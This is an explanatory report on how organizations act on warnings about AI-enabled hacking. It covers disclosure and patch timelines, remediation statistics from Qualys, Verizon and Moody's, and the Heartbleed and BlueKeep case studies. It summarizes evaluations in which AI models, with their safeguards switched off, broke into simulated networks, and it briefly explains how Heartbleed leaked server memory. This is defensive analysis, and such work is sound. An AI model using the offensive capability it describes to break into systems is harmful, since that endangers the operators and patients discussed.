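# How organizations respond to warnings about AI-enabled hacking

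## What is a warning about AI hacking ability, and what counts as acting on it?

Nearly all software contains vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are errors in the code or its configuration that an attacker can use to read data, take over a machine or shut it down. For decades, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of it) required skilled people. AI models can now do both, and the companies that build them and government testing bodies publish reports on how well they do it. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview as a model that could "reshape cybersecurity" (Anthropic, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, later published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In its tests, two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated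 company network in every run they completed.

AISI and the developers want other organizations to strengthen their defenses in response. It is hard to find out whether they do, because a hospital board, for example, can discuss a report and approve a security budget without anyone fixing any of the flaws in the hospital's servers.

### The life of a vulnerability

A software flaw stays dangerous until two groups act. The maintainer, the person, group or company that writes the software, must produce a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw. The operator, the organization that runs the software, must then install the patch. Some companies are both, such as a cloud provider that runs software its own engineers wrote.

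Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a remote-access program that hospital staff use to log in from home. Until a patch exists, specialists call the flaw a zero-day. The researcher tells the maintainer privately and delays publication to leave time for a patch, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the repair of flaws, divides this process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Delays can begin at the reporting phase, because some maintainers are hard to contact and others never answer. A maintainer who answers must reproduce the flaw, which a vague report can make impossible, and weigh it against the developers' other work. If many products share the flawed component, several companies have to agree on a date, and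 each works at its own pace.

The maintainer then releases the patch with a public advisory, which normally includes a CVE number that others can use to look up the flaw. Operators do the remaining work. In CERT/CC's table of roles, they rank the available fixes, receive the advisory and install the patch, but they don't find, validate or repair the flaw.

Finders often set the maintainer a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before January 1, 2027. For reports from that date on, the company aims to publish details after 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out, if that comes sooner. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't respond for 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.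 It also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings.

All of these dates concern the maintainer. The only allowance for operators is that Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. This delay protects them imperfectly, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maintainer changed.

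Operators also have more patches to install than before. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A large share of the world's servers run on the Linux kernel.

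*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) describes five phases of patching within an operator, in which staff learn of the patch and download it, decide how urgently their systems need it, test it, install it, and check that everything still works. The researchers followed an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers, and analyzed 132 tasks that ran late between 2016 and 2021. Most delays arose during installation, and the most prominent cause was coordination between the people involved. One browser upgrade that the teams expected to finish in a week took almost 11 months. A price quote was awaiting the agency's approval in September 2018, and in October the two sides were still confirming whether the agency had approved it. Because the researchers selected late tasks from one outsourcing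 arrangement, the study is good evidence of where patching is delayed in a health service, but not of how often.

### Four kinds of warning

A warning is easiest to act on when it specifies the flaw, who has to deal with it, what they should do and by when. Warnings about hacking vary widely in how much of this they include.

A capability report describes what a model can do in hacking tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is typical. AISI built a simulated corporate network where a full takeover requires 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The model also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could do a year earlier. Zero Energy, the network in the December report, is harder. AISI spent five months on it and did not deliberately leave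 a way in. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that the model solved it in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary user can do with it.

A hospital that reads these results learns that networks like its own may be easy to break into, but very little about which of its servers to fix. The warnings are also addressed to a broad audience. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is addressed to "all organisations". The UK government had earlier sent business leaders an open letter recommending the same steps it recommends against ordinary attacks. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists these steps, which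 include a certification scheme for basic defenses called Cyber Essentials. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) likewise told organizations to patch promptly and to expose fewer systems to untrusted networks. The advice is sound, but it contains no new instruction or deadline for an organization that has neglected it for years.

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. A test of general ability is partly a forecast about flaws that nobody has found yet. A developer whose model has found real flaws has to keep them secret until maintainers have had time to patch them. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage.

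An incident report describes a real attack in which someone used an AI model, so it shows that the threat exists outside the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC staff wrote in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September across several sectors, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Operators could in principle have dealt with those weaknesses already. If investigators name the flaw that let the attackers in, other operators can check for it, whereas a report about a trend leaves them to work out what to do.

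A vulnerability notification tells an operator that its own system has a known flaw. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, distinguish this from disclosure, in which a finder tells a maintainer about a new flaw. They recommend that a notification include the affected domain names, internet addresses and ports, and the problem found there, so that the operator can investigate quickly. The sender is often a university researcher or a nonprofit with no power over the operator, and any deadline is hard to enforce.

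An official order comes from a body with legal authority over the recipient. For example, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, orders federal civilian agencies to fix listed security flaws by set dates, but private hospitals have no duty to obey those orders.

| Kind of warning | Specific flaw | Specific recipient | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability report | Rarely | Rarely; often "all organisations" | General advice | No |
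| Incident report | Sometimes | Sometimes a sector or the users of one product | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Vulnerability notification | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely enforceable |
| Official order | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Maintainers get more specific warnings than operators do. When a model finds a flaw, the maintainer receives a private report about a particular piece of code, usually with a publication date. The operators who will have to install the patch have only general warnings in the meantime.

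### From a warning to a fix

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes what happens between hearing a warning and acting on it, based on studies of people facing floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and similar hazards. People must first receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, and whether they have to do it now. If they are uncertain at any point, they tend to look for more information, sometimes until it is too late.

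For an organization, these questions become five conditions. The warning must reach someone, who must believe it, judge it relevant and get a decision from whoever controls the systems. The organization must then have the capacity to carry out that decision. The comparison with households is loose, because a person who hears a siren can simply leave the house, whereas in an organization the reader, the decision-maker and the engineer are usually different people, and each may raise the same doubts again.

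A hypothetical hospital has 400 servers, a security manager and two engineers. The manager reads about Zero Energy in a newsletter, so the warning has reached someone. But Chen and van der Ham-de Vos found that notifications fail to reach a large share of operators because of inaccurate contact records, bounced emails and spam filters.

The manager believes the result, but the head of IT has reasonable doubts. In April AISI wrote that its test networks lacked active defenders, and that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, which answers part of the objection, but it is still a simulation.

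The manager cannot tell from the test results whether any of this concerns the hospital, so one of the engineers checks the hospital's own servers and finds 50 known flaws. One is in the remote-access program, whose maintainer released a patch two months ago. The engineer's finding is in effect a vulnerability notification, which nobody had sent the hospital.

The engineers have to cut off remote access for an evening to install the patch, and the operations director has to agree. Lindell and Perry write that people often put off protective measures until the threat seems immediate enough to justify the disruption. Without a deadline, they tend to monitor the situation passively. Their example is an earthquake forecast of a 67% chance within 30 years, and a capability report resembles that forecast more than a hurricane warning. Vague advice adds to the hesitation. Lindell and Perry describe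 notices that tell households to boil their drinking water but leave out whether they should also boil water for making ice or brushing teeth. A director told to "patch promptly" has similar questions, such as which servers can go down and whether the engineers may skip testing.

Even after the director agrees, the engineers need a test machine and a free evening. Some of the hospital's scanners run software that only the device maker can update. Researchers who warned operators about Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, had a similar problem. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that they left out 56% of the vulnerable machines they had detected, because these were embedded devices that administrators probably could not fix. The hospital can still apply a mitigation to its scanners, which is a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, such as disconnecting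 the device from the internet.

An official order can shorten the process between a warning and action. Lindell and Perry note that an extremely credible or powerful source may obtain immediate compliance without any explanation. However, an order does not relieve the shortage of engineers.

### A scale of response

An organization can stop at any of these points, so it helps to grade its response on five levels. The lowest is attention, as when the hospital's manager forwards the article and the board puts it on the agenda. The second is planning, as when the board asks for a schedule under which engineers would patch internet-facing servers within a week. At the next level the hospital spends money, perhaps on a third engineer. At the fourth it changes settings or rules, for instance by letting engineers install urgent patches without waiting for a monthly meeting. At the highest level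 the engineers fix flaws, for instance by installing the patch on the remote-access server and confirming that it took effect.

Disconnecting a scanner belongs on the fourth rung because the flaw is still there when someone reconnects the machine. Changing a setting counts as closing a flaw only if the bad setting was the flaw.

Organizations do not always go through the stages of a response in order. An engineer may install a patch the evening it is released, without a plan or budget, and automatic updates fix flaws even where nobody has read a warning. A fixed flaw is therefore only weak evidence by itself that a warning worked.

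Surveys mostly measure early steps, such as whether the board discussed AI or raised the budget. A security manager can answer those questions from memory, but is unlikely to know the state of each of 400 servers. People also like to give answers that make them look good, and those who fill in a security survey may be more attentive to security than those who ignore it.

A network scan measures whether organizations have fixed their systems. A program contacts machines across the internet and infers from their replies whether a given flaw is present. By repeating the scan, researchers can calculate a remediation rate, the share of affected systems that operators have fixed by a stated date. Scans usually miss machines behind a firewall, and a server that stops replying may be offline for reasons unrelated to security. They also don't measure plans or budgets. If a hospital has bought tools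 and rewritten its rules but hasn't yet had time to install the fixes, it will look responsive in a survey but vulnerable in a scan, because the two measure different things.

Capability reports are especially hard to judge this way because they don't name a flaw to scan for. A researcher has to choose a set of flaws, compare how fast operators fixed such flaws before and after the report, and allow for other events in between, such as a major attack. The number of new flaws also matters. Suppose 50 new flaws a month used to affect the hospital, and its engineers fixed 40. After the report they work harder and fix 60 a month, but 100 new flaws now arrive each month. The engineers are fixing 50% more flaws than before, but the remediation rate has fallen from 80% to 60% and the backlog grows by 40 a month instead of 10.

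## How quickly do organizations fix flaws they know about?

The share of flaws that organizations have fixed depends on when it is measured. Among flaws that attackers had used in real attacks, operators in 2025 had fixed about a third of cases one week after the official warning, two-thirds after four weeks and four-fifths after three months. Researchers plot such counts as a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still open at each time after the starting date.

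Most of the large datasets cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks. In early 2026 the catalogue held about 1,500 of the more than 320,000 flaws with a CVE number. Operators have a stronger reason to fix these than almost any others, so the speeds below are probably faster than for ordinary flaws.

### Reading a survival curve

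Statisticians write S(t) for the share of flaws still open t days after counting starts. If S(14) is 80%, operators have fixed one flaw in five by day 14. The median time to fix a flaw is the day S(t) reaches 50%.

The simplest curve assumes that operators close the same fraction of the remaining flaws every day. With a median of 43 days, that fraction is 1.6%. The share still open halves every 43 days, so after t days it is S(t) = 2^(−t/43). About 95% of the flaws would be open after 3 days, 80% after 14, 38% after 60 and 0.3% after a year.

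Studies usually end before every flaw is fixed. If a flaw has been open for 40 days when the study ends, researchers know only that the repair takes longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these flaws out makes operators look faster than they are, because the omitted repairs are mostly slow ones.

The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual way to estimate how long flaws stay open when a study ends before all of them are fixed. It uses each flaw for as long as it was observed. Suppose a hospital's scanner finds 100 flaws and the engineers fix 30 within a month of detection. Another 20 are still open but were found only a month before the study ends, so their second month isn't observed. Of the other 50, the engineers fix 10 in the second month, which is 20%. The estimated share still open after two months is therefore 70% × 80%, or 56%. This assumes that the engineers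 would have fixed the 20 recent flaws at the same rate as the other 50.

Many companies instead report a mean time to patch, which usually counts only flaws that have been fixed. Suppose a flaw affects ten of the hospital's servers. The engineers patch eight of them after 5 days and leave the other two unpatched, so the mean time to patch is 5 days. If they patch the last two on day 300, the hospital is safer, but its mean rises to 64 days.

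### The measured curve

The most detailed curve comes from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). Qualys, which sells scanners and patching software, analyzed 1.01 billion records from its customers' systems. Each record is one KEV flaw on one machine, so a flaw on 500 laptops counts 500 times. The records cover four yearly cycles from November 2021 to October 2025. The table measures time from the day CISA added the flaw to the catalogue.

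| Days after listing | Still open at a constant rate (median 43 days) | Still open, 2023–24 cycle | Still open, 2024–25 cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 27% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 5% | 9% |

The measured curves fall much faster than the constant-rate curve at first, partly because operators had fixed 12% to 17% of cases before CISA listed the flaw. The measured curves flatten later. In the 2023–24 cycle, operators closed almost 4% of the remaining cases per day between days 7 and 28, but only about 0.3% per day in the second half of the year.

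A mixture of easy and hard machines would produce this shape. Many laptops update themselves within days, while a server with no clear owner, or one that managers won't allow to go offline, may take a year. After the first month, most of the machines left are the hard ones. Qualys attributes the long delays to causes such as unclear ownership, old systems and limited hours for making changes. A forecast therefore needs to account for how long a flaw has already been open. Nearly two-thirds of the cases open at three months were still open at six. If cases had closed at a constant rate with a median of 43 days, fewer than a quarter would have remained open.

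The tail of the 2024–25 curve is less certain than it looks in the table. Qualys counted 47.3 million cases open at day 364, almost the same as the 47.1 million open when observation ended. It therefore seems to have counted cases it had watched for only a few months as if they had stayed open all year, which would overstate how many remained open. Qualys warns of the opposite error, that short observation can make the tail look modestly better than it is. Both problems affect the figures for days 7 and 28 less, and the curve for the earlier cycle flattens in the same way.

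In the same data, the mean time from detection to closure can mislead because it leaves out every case that was still open. It fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days between the last two cycles, while the share of cases still open four weeks after listing rose from 27% to 35%.

Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that defenders were working as fast as before but had more to fix. His evidence is that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days, but that median also omits the open cases. The share of cases still open a week after the scanner's first detection is better evidence for his claim. It rose by only 2 percentage points, from 58% to 60%, while the share still open a week after CISA's listing rose by 8 points. So operators responded to a scanner's finding almost as quickly as before. Part of the 8-point rise came from a fall in the share of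 cases fixed before the listing, from 17% to 12%. Operators made 30% more of these early repairs than in the previous cycle, but the total number of cases grew by 78%.

### How 26% fixed and a 43-day median can both be true

Organizations fully remediated 26% of their flaws listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full remediation rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures, two of the most quoted on patching, come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, pooled scanner data from more than 13,000 organizations, with Qualys among the contributors. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025, but the patching study included any flaw the scanners found that CISA had listed by the end of 2025, however old.

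These figures don't conflict, because they have different denominators. If both covered the same flaws, organizations that fixed half of them within 43 days would have fixed far more than 26% by the end of the year.

The 26% is a share of 515,170 pairs, each made up of one flaw and one organization that had it. Verizon counted a pair as fully remediated only if the organization had fixed the flaw on every affected machine. Organizations had fixed none of the affected machines in another 16% of pairs, and only some of them in the remaining 58% or so. For the 43-day figure, Verizon calculated the median repair time at each of 10,597 companies, counting only finished repairs, and the middle company's median was 43 days.

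A hypothetical company has 16 KEV flaws, the typical number in 2025. It fully fixes four of them, on days 10, 40, 46 and 90, fixes nine on only some machines, and leaves three untouched. The company has fully fixed 25% of its flaws, and the median time for those four fixes is 43 days. A survival curve that also included the other 12 flaws would never fall below 75%, so it would have no median.

The difference between fixing one machine and fixing every machine in a company also explains most of the gap between Verizon's 26% and the Qualys data, in which operators eventually closed 91% of individual cases. If a flaw affects 14 machines and each has a 91% chance of repair, the chance that the company fixes all 14 is about 27%. This calculation unrealistically assumes that repairs are independent. A company with a poor process will miss many machines together, and the 16% of pairs with no repairs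 at all suggest that this is common.

Verizon found a similar pattern in cloud accounts that lacked a properly configured second login check. Organizations fixed half of the cases in about a month, but only 23% of organizations fixed all of theirs. Some partial repairs may be reasonable, for instance if the unfixed machine isn't connected to anything important. But an attacker may need only one machine, so the share of organizations that fixed every case is closer to what a hospital board should ask about.

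### Slower figures from Moody's and ENISA

*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) covers about 9,500 companies and public bodies whose debt Moody's rates, using data from Bitsight, an affiliate that scans systems from the public internet. Half of the KEV flaws no longer appeared in the scans after 87 days, compared with 107 days for other flaws. The median was 59 days for flaws that criminals had used in ransomware attacks, in which they lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

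Moody's first published these medians of 87 and 107 days in April 2026. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) says they appeared again in an October report that still relied on Bitsight data from February. The October figures are therefore not a new measurement.

In November 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a survey in which 45% of companies that run IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). These delays also expose the companies' customers. If a hospital's contractor is slow to patch, the hospital's own engineers may be unable to speed up the repair.

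| Source | Clock starts | Method | What counts as a repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | CISA lists the flaw | Customers' own scanners | Flaw gone from one machine | 35% open after 28 days |
| Verizon | Scanner first detects the flaw | Organizations' own scanners | Flaw gone from every affected machine | 26% fully fixed; median 43 days for those |
| Moody’s | Bitsight first detects the flaw | Scans from the internet | Flaw out of view for 15 days | Median 87 days |
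| ENISA | Respondent decides | Survey | Respondent decides | 45% take over three months |

The 87-day median is longer than Verizon's 43 days partly because Moody's included unfixed flaws in its curve. The two companies also looked at different machines. Bitsight sees only internet-facing machines, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, and tracks roughly 35% of KEV flaws. Organizations that pay for an internal scanner may also be more careful than average.

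Bitsight's external scans can't see machines behind a firewall, so if a hospital moves an unpatched server behind one, Bitsight records the flaw as fixed. Bitsight also often needs days or weeks before it can detect a new flaw, so measuring from public disclosure would give a time longer than 87 days.

Averages also depend on how much weight each flaw gets. Tenable, which also contributed to Verizon's data, reported in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that more than half of affected machines remained unfixed in nearly every category of product. That is hard to reconcile with Qualys's 91% unless Tenable's averages give rare products as much weight as common ones. A Windows flaw on millions of laptops far outweighs a flaw in a rare product when every machine counts equally, and operators can patch laptops automatically. Network equipment takes longer to patch. Qualys measured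 a median of 232 days to fix one flaw in the software that runs Cisco's routers and switches.

A snapshot of open flaws can make patching look even slower, because flaws that take a long time to fix accumulate in the count. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old. Suppose ten flaws reach the hospital each week, and its engineers fix nine after a week and the tenth after two years. On any given day, about 80% of the hospital's open flaws would be more than 90 days old.

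### Differences by size and sector

Organizations with large networks are more likely to have an old, unpatched flaw somewhere, even though they seem to fix flaws at least as fast as others. In an average month of 2025, Moody's found a KEV flaw at least 45 days old at 78% of organizations in the top tenth by number of internet-facing systems, and at 7.2% of those in the bottom tenth. Having more machines can explain the difference. An organization that fails to patch 1% of its exposed machines will probably have about ten open flaws if it has 1,000 such machines, and none if it has 20.

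The same caution applies to a survey of 1,300 security leaders by the software security company Chainguard. *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that 66% of security leaders at those companies said this happened at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue under $250 million. Large companies have more flaws to leave open, and their security leaders may also have better records of them. The reasons leaders gave are more informative than these percentages. Large companies most often cited disruption to operations (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), while smaller ones cited trouble testing patches (59%).

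Speed differs more clearly by sector. In the Moody's data, schools, universities and telecommunications companies had many old flaws and were slow to fix them, while banks did well on both measures. Software companies had many old flaws but were among the fastest to fix them, so a large backlog doesn't always mean a company is slow to fix flaws. The results also differ by country. In Japan, 85% of non-financial companies had a KEV flaw at least 45 days old, compared with 41% of financial institutions.

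ENISA's findings on European sectors partly agree with Moody's. Public administrations often take longer than three months to patch, according to it-daily, and heise online's *Cybersecurity* places banking, telecommunications and electricity among the strongest sectors. ENISA's high ranking for telecommunications contradicts Moody's, probably because ENISA rated the maturity of security management, which can be high even in a sector that patches slowly, while Moody's counted visible flaws.

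Patching speed may also be a poor predictor of who gets hacked. Moody's found no clear relationship between a sector's average patching speed and its cyber incidents, but sectors with more old KEV flaws had more incidents afterwards. Its analysts think a few serious flaws left open for a long time cause much of the damage. If they are right, an organization can shorten its median patching time and remain about as easy to break into.

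### How fast attackers are

Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure, or its patch, and its first known use in an attack. Published averages for 2025 differ by more than seven weeks. Google's threat researchers, cited by Qualys, put the mean at −7 days, meaning that attackers used a flaw an average of one week before a patch was available. The 2024 mean was −1 day. The security company Flashpoint measured from public disclosure and got an average of 44 days, down from 115 in 2024, according to Moody's. Flashpoint's average appears to cover only flaws that attackers first used after disclosure, so it can't be negative.

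As with patching times, one extreme value can distort the mean time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers. Suppose attackers begin using nine flaws 10 days after disclosure and a tenth 182 days before it, as happened with one Windows flaw in the Qualys study. The mean is about −9 days, even though operators had 10 days' notice for nine of the ten flaws.

Attacks on or before the day of disclosure are still common among the most serious flaws. Qualys assembled full timelines for 52 KEV flaws and found that attackers had exploited half of them before disclosure and three more on the same day. For 88% of the 52, the average organization finished patching after the first attack. Qualys chose flaws whose exploitation was well documented, which probably favors famous cases, so the 88% doesn't apply to KEV flaws in general.

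Verizon's 43 days for repairs and Flashpoint's 44 days for first known attacks aren't comparable. Verizon's figure covers only repairs that organizations finished, and Flashpoint's covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority. The first known attack is also on somebody else, so a hospital that patches on day 30, weeks after that attack, may still do so before attackers reach it.

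Late patching is also worthwhile because attackers keep using old flaws. Verizon found that attackers used nearly half of 991 KEV flaws with recent attack activity almost every day. About 80% of those near-daily targets had received their CVE numbers before 2024.

Attackers began exploiting an average of 18 flaws a month between January and August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025, according to Google figures cited in *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* (Selden, 2026).

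### A baseline from before Mythos

Verizon's patching data end in 2025 and Moody's data in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. They provide a baseline for patching speed but cannot show how anyone responded to the announcement. As Poireault notes, Moody's wrote in its October report that "remediation times may also have changed" since February. ENISA published its survey after April, but a single survey cannot show a change over time.

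In the four Qualys cycles that form the baseline, the share of cases still open 28 days after listing was 45%, 35%, 27% and 35%. A fall from 35% to 30% after April 2026 would be well within that range and could have happened without any warning about AI. A share well below 27% would be better evidence that organizations had responded to the warnings.

The share of cases still open a week after detection has been more stable, staying between 58% and 64% in all four cycles despite three years of spending on new tools and processes. Verizon suggests that this may be close to a natural limit on how fast organizations can patch. It is more likely a limit on patching that waits for tests, approvals and a scheduled time, since a laptop that updates itself needs none of these. If a later scan finds that organizations fix well over half of their cases in the first week, many of them have probably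 changed how they patch.

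## Does publicity or a real attack make organizations patch faster?

News coverage seems to make organizations patch faster, but mainly in the first days or weeks. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, the 100 most popular websites all fixed it within two days. Two months later, hundreds of thousands of other machines were still vulnerable, and the number had almost stopped falling. There is less evidence that real attacks speed up patching. When attackers began using a Windows flaw called BlueKeep in 2019, scans showed no visible change in the pace of patching.

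### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many servers use to encrypt connections. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message for it to repeat. The sender also states the message's length, which vulnerable versions didn't check. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL published the flaw and a patch on April 7, 2014.

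In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues measured the response by repeatedly scanning the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of internet addresses. Their scanner tested servers without reading their memory, by sending an empty heartbeat message that vulnerable servers answered and patched ones ignored. It missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, seemingly at random, so the counts are slightly too low but the trend should be right.

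At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable at first, but only five still were after 22 hours. Among the top million, an estimated 24% to 55% of sites offering encrypted connections were vulnerable at the start, and 11% still were at the first scan two days later. Operators had therefore fixed between about half and four-fifths of the vulnerable sites in two days. In the Qualys data on flaws known to have been exploited, operators had fixed only about a third of cases a week after the official listing.

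Some of this speed came from private warnings. Google patched its servers on March 21, the day one of its employees found the flaw. CloudFlare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other sites, also heard about it and acted before April 7. The makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, learned of the flaw only when it became public, which delayed the patch for their users.

Patching slowed sharply after two weeks. By June 4, 3.1% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Among all encrypted web servers, the vulnerable share fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same eight weeks, and almost half of that fall happened in one day, when a few hosting companies patched many of their machines. Ten networks, nearly all run by hosting or cloud companies, had contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. A count of machines can therefore drop steeply when a few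 companies act, even if thousands of small operators do nothing.

A separate set of scans by the security company Errata Security (2014) found a similar plateau. It counted about 600,000 vulnerable systems at first and 318,239 a month later, in May. The second count is doubtful, because only 22 million systems answered the scan, compared with 28 million before, and the company suspected that some networks had blocked it. If the second scan missed vulnerable systems at the same rate as others, about 405,000 were left, and the fall was a third instead of almost half. Errata Security's *300k vulnerable to Heartbleed two months later* (2014) reported 309,197 in June, hardly lower than in May.

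Patching alone did not fully repair a server, because attackers might already have copied its encryption key. Operators also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity. Durumeric and colleagues found that 73% of the popular sites still vulnerable on April 9 patched within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had been stolen.

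This comparison is informative because both repairs had the same publicity. Replacing a certificate takes extra work, and the researchers suspect that many operators thought their key was unlikely to be stolen. An earlier flaw supports that explanation. In 2008 an error in the Debian version of Linux made encryption keys easy to guess, so operators could be certain that the old ones were unsafe. They replaced certificates faster than operators did after Heartbleed, but somewhat more slowly than operators who only had to patch Heartbleed.

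### An email to the operators who had not patched

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether they could get the remaining operators to act. A scan on April 24 had found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The researchers excluded embedded devices and two large blocks of addresses whose registered owners didn't manage the machines, which left about 150,000. They then looked up the email address each machine's network publishes for abuse complaints, which gave them about 4,600 contacts.

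The researchers randomly split the contacts in half. On April 28, they emailed the first group of 2,308 contacts a message that listed each contact's vulnerable machines, explained the flaw and linked to a repair guide. The second group received the same email on May 7, so it served as a control group for the first eight days.

| Time since the first emails | Notified contacts that had begun patching | Contacts not yet notified |
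|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The emails raised the share by about 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 47%. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the emails are very likely the cause. The second group caught up after its own notification, and both reached about 57% within a couple of weeks.

These percentages overstate how many machines were fixed. A contact counted as having begun patching if it had fixed at least one machine on its list, so a hosting company that fixed one server out of a thousand would count. The researchers also compared two full scans from April 24 and May 1, and found that operators had fixed only 0.36% of the vulnerable machines that could be tested both times. That figure includes embedded devices and leaves out machines whose certificate had changed, so it is probably too low for ordinary servers.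 Even so, it suggests that many contacts fixed only a small share of their vulnerable machines.

Seventeen contacts answered a follow-up survey. All had known about Heartbleed and made some repairs before the email came. When the researchers asked why machines were still vulnerable, the most common answers were that the organization didn't control those servers or that its own scans had missed them. For these operators, the useful part of the email was the list of machines. The sample is tiny and includes only people who had replied warmly. More than 77% of notified contacts never replied, but 59% of those had patched something after three weeks.

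Both groups had been exposed to the same weeks of headlines, so the experiment shows what a specific notice adds to publicity but not how much patching the publicity itself produced. Operators may also have trusted the email more because they had heard of Heartbleed. Zeng, Li and colleagues later sent notices about less famous faults and found a moderate effect, similar to or smaller than in earlier experiments (*Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*).

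### BlueKeep

The warnings about BlueKeep were more like a report on AI hacking ability than those about Heartbleed were, because officials warned for months about a mass attack that had not happened. They were still much more specific than such a report, since they named one flaw that operators could patch.

The flaw was in the Windows service that lets people control a computer remotely. Microsoft released updates on May 14, 2019, for versions from Windows XP to Windows 7, according to BornCity's *Windows* (2019). Microsoft and the US National Security Agency urged operators to install them. The US Department of Homeland Security then tested an attack and confirmed it worked, according to Bitsight.

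People feared a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm had spread around the world through another Windows flaw, two months after Microsoft released a patch for that flaw. Operators in 2019 therefore had a recent example of what could happen if they delayed patching.

Two weeks after the BlueKeep patch, Robert Graham of Errata Security found about 950,000 vulnerable systems on the public internet, TechTarget reported. Bitsight used the same tool and counted 972,829 on May 31. Dark Reading's *800K Systems Still Vulnerable to BlueKeep* reported 805,665 as of July 2. Bitsight's *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems* (Dahlberg, 2019) reported 788,214 on July 23, or 81% of the May 31 count. The average decline slowed from more than 5,000 systems a day before July 2 to 831 a day afterward.

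| Flaw and source | Earlier period | Fall in vulnerable machines | Later period | Fall in vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues | Days 2 to 16 | 57% | Days 16 to 58 | 27% |
| Heartbleed, Errata Security | First month | 47% | Next six weeks | 3% |
| BlueKeep, Dahlberg | Days 17 to 49 | 17% | Days 49 to 70 | 2% |

The BlueKeep counts in the table began more than two weeks after the patch, so they miss any rapid response in that period, including automatic updates. At the same stage, the Heartbleed curve had already flattened. Heartbleed exposure fell by 27% over the six weeks from day 16, which is not very different from BlueKeep's 19% fall over the seven and a half weeks from day 17. The table is therefore weak evidence that operators took BlueKeep much less seriously than Heartbleed.

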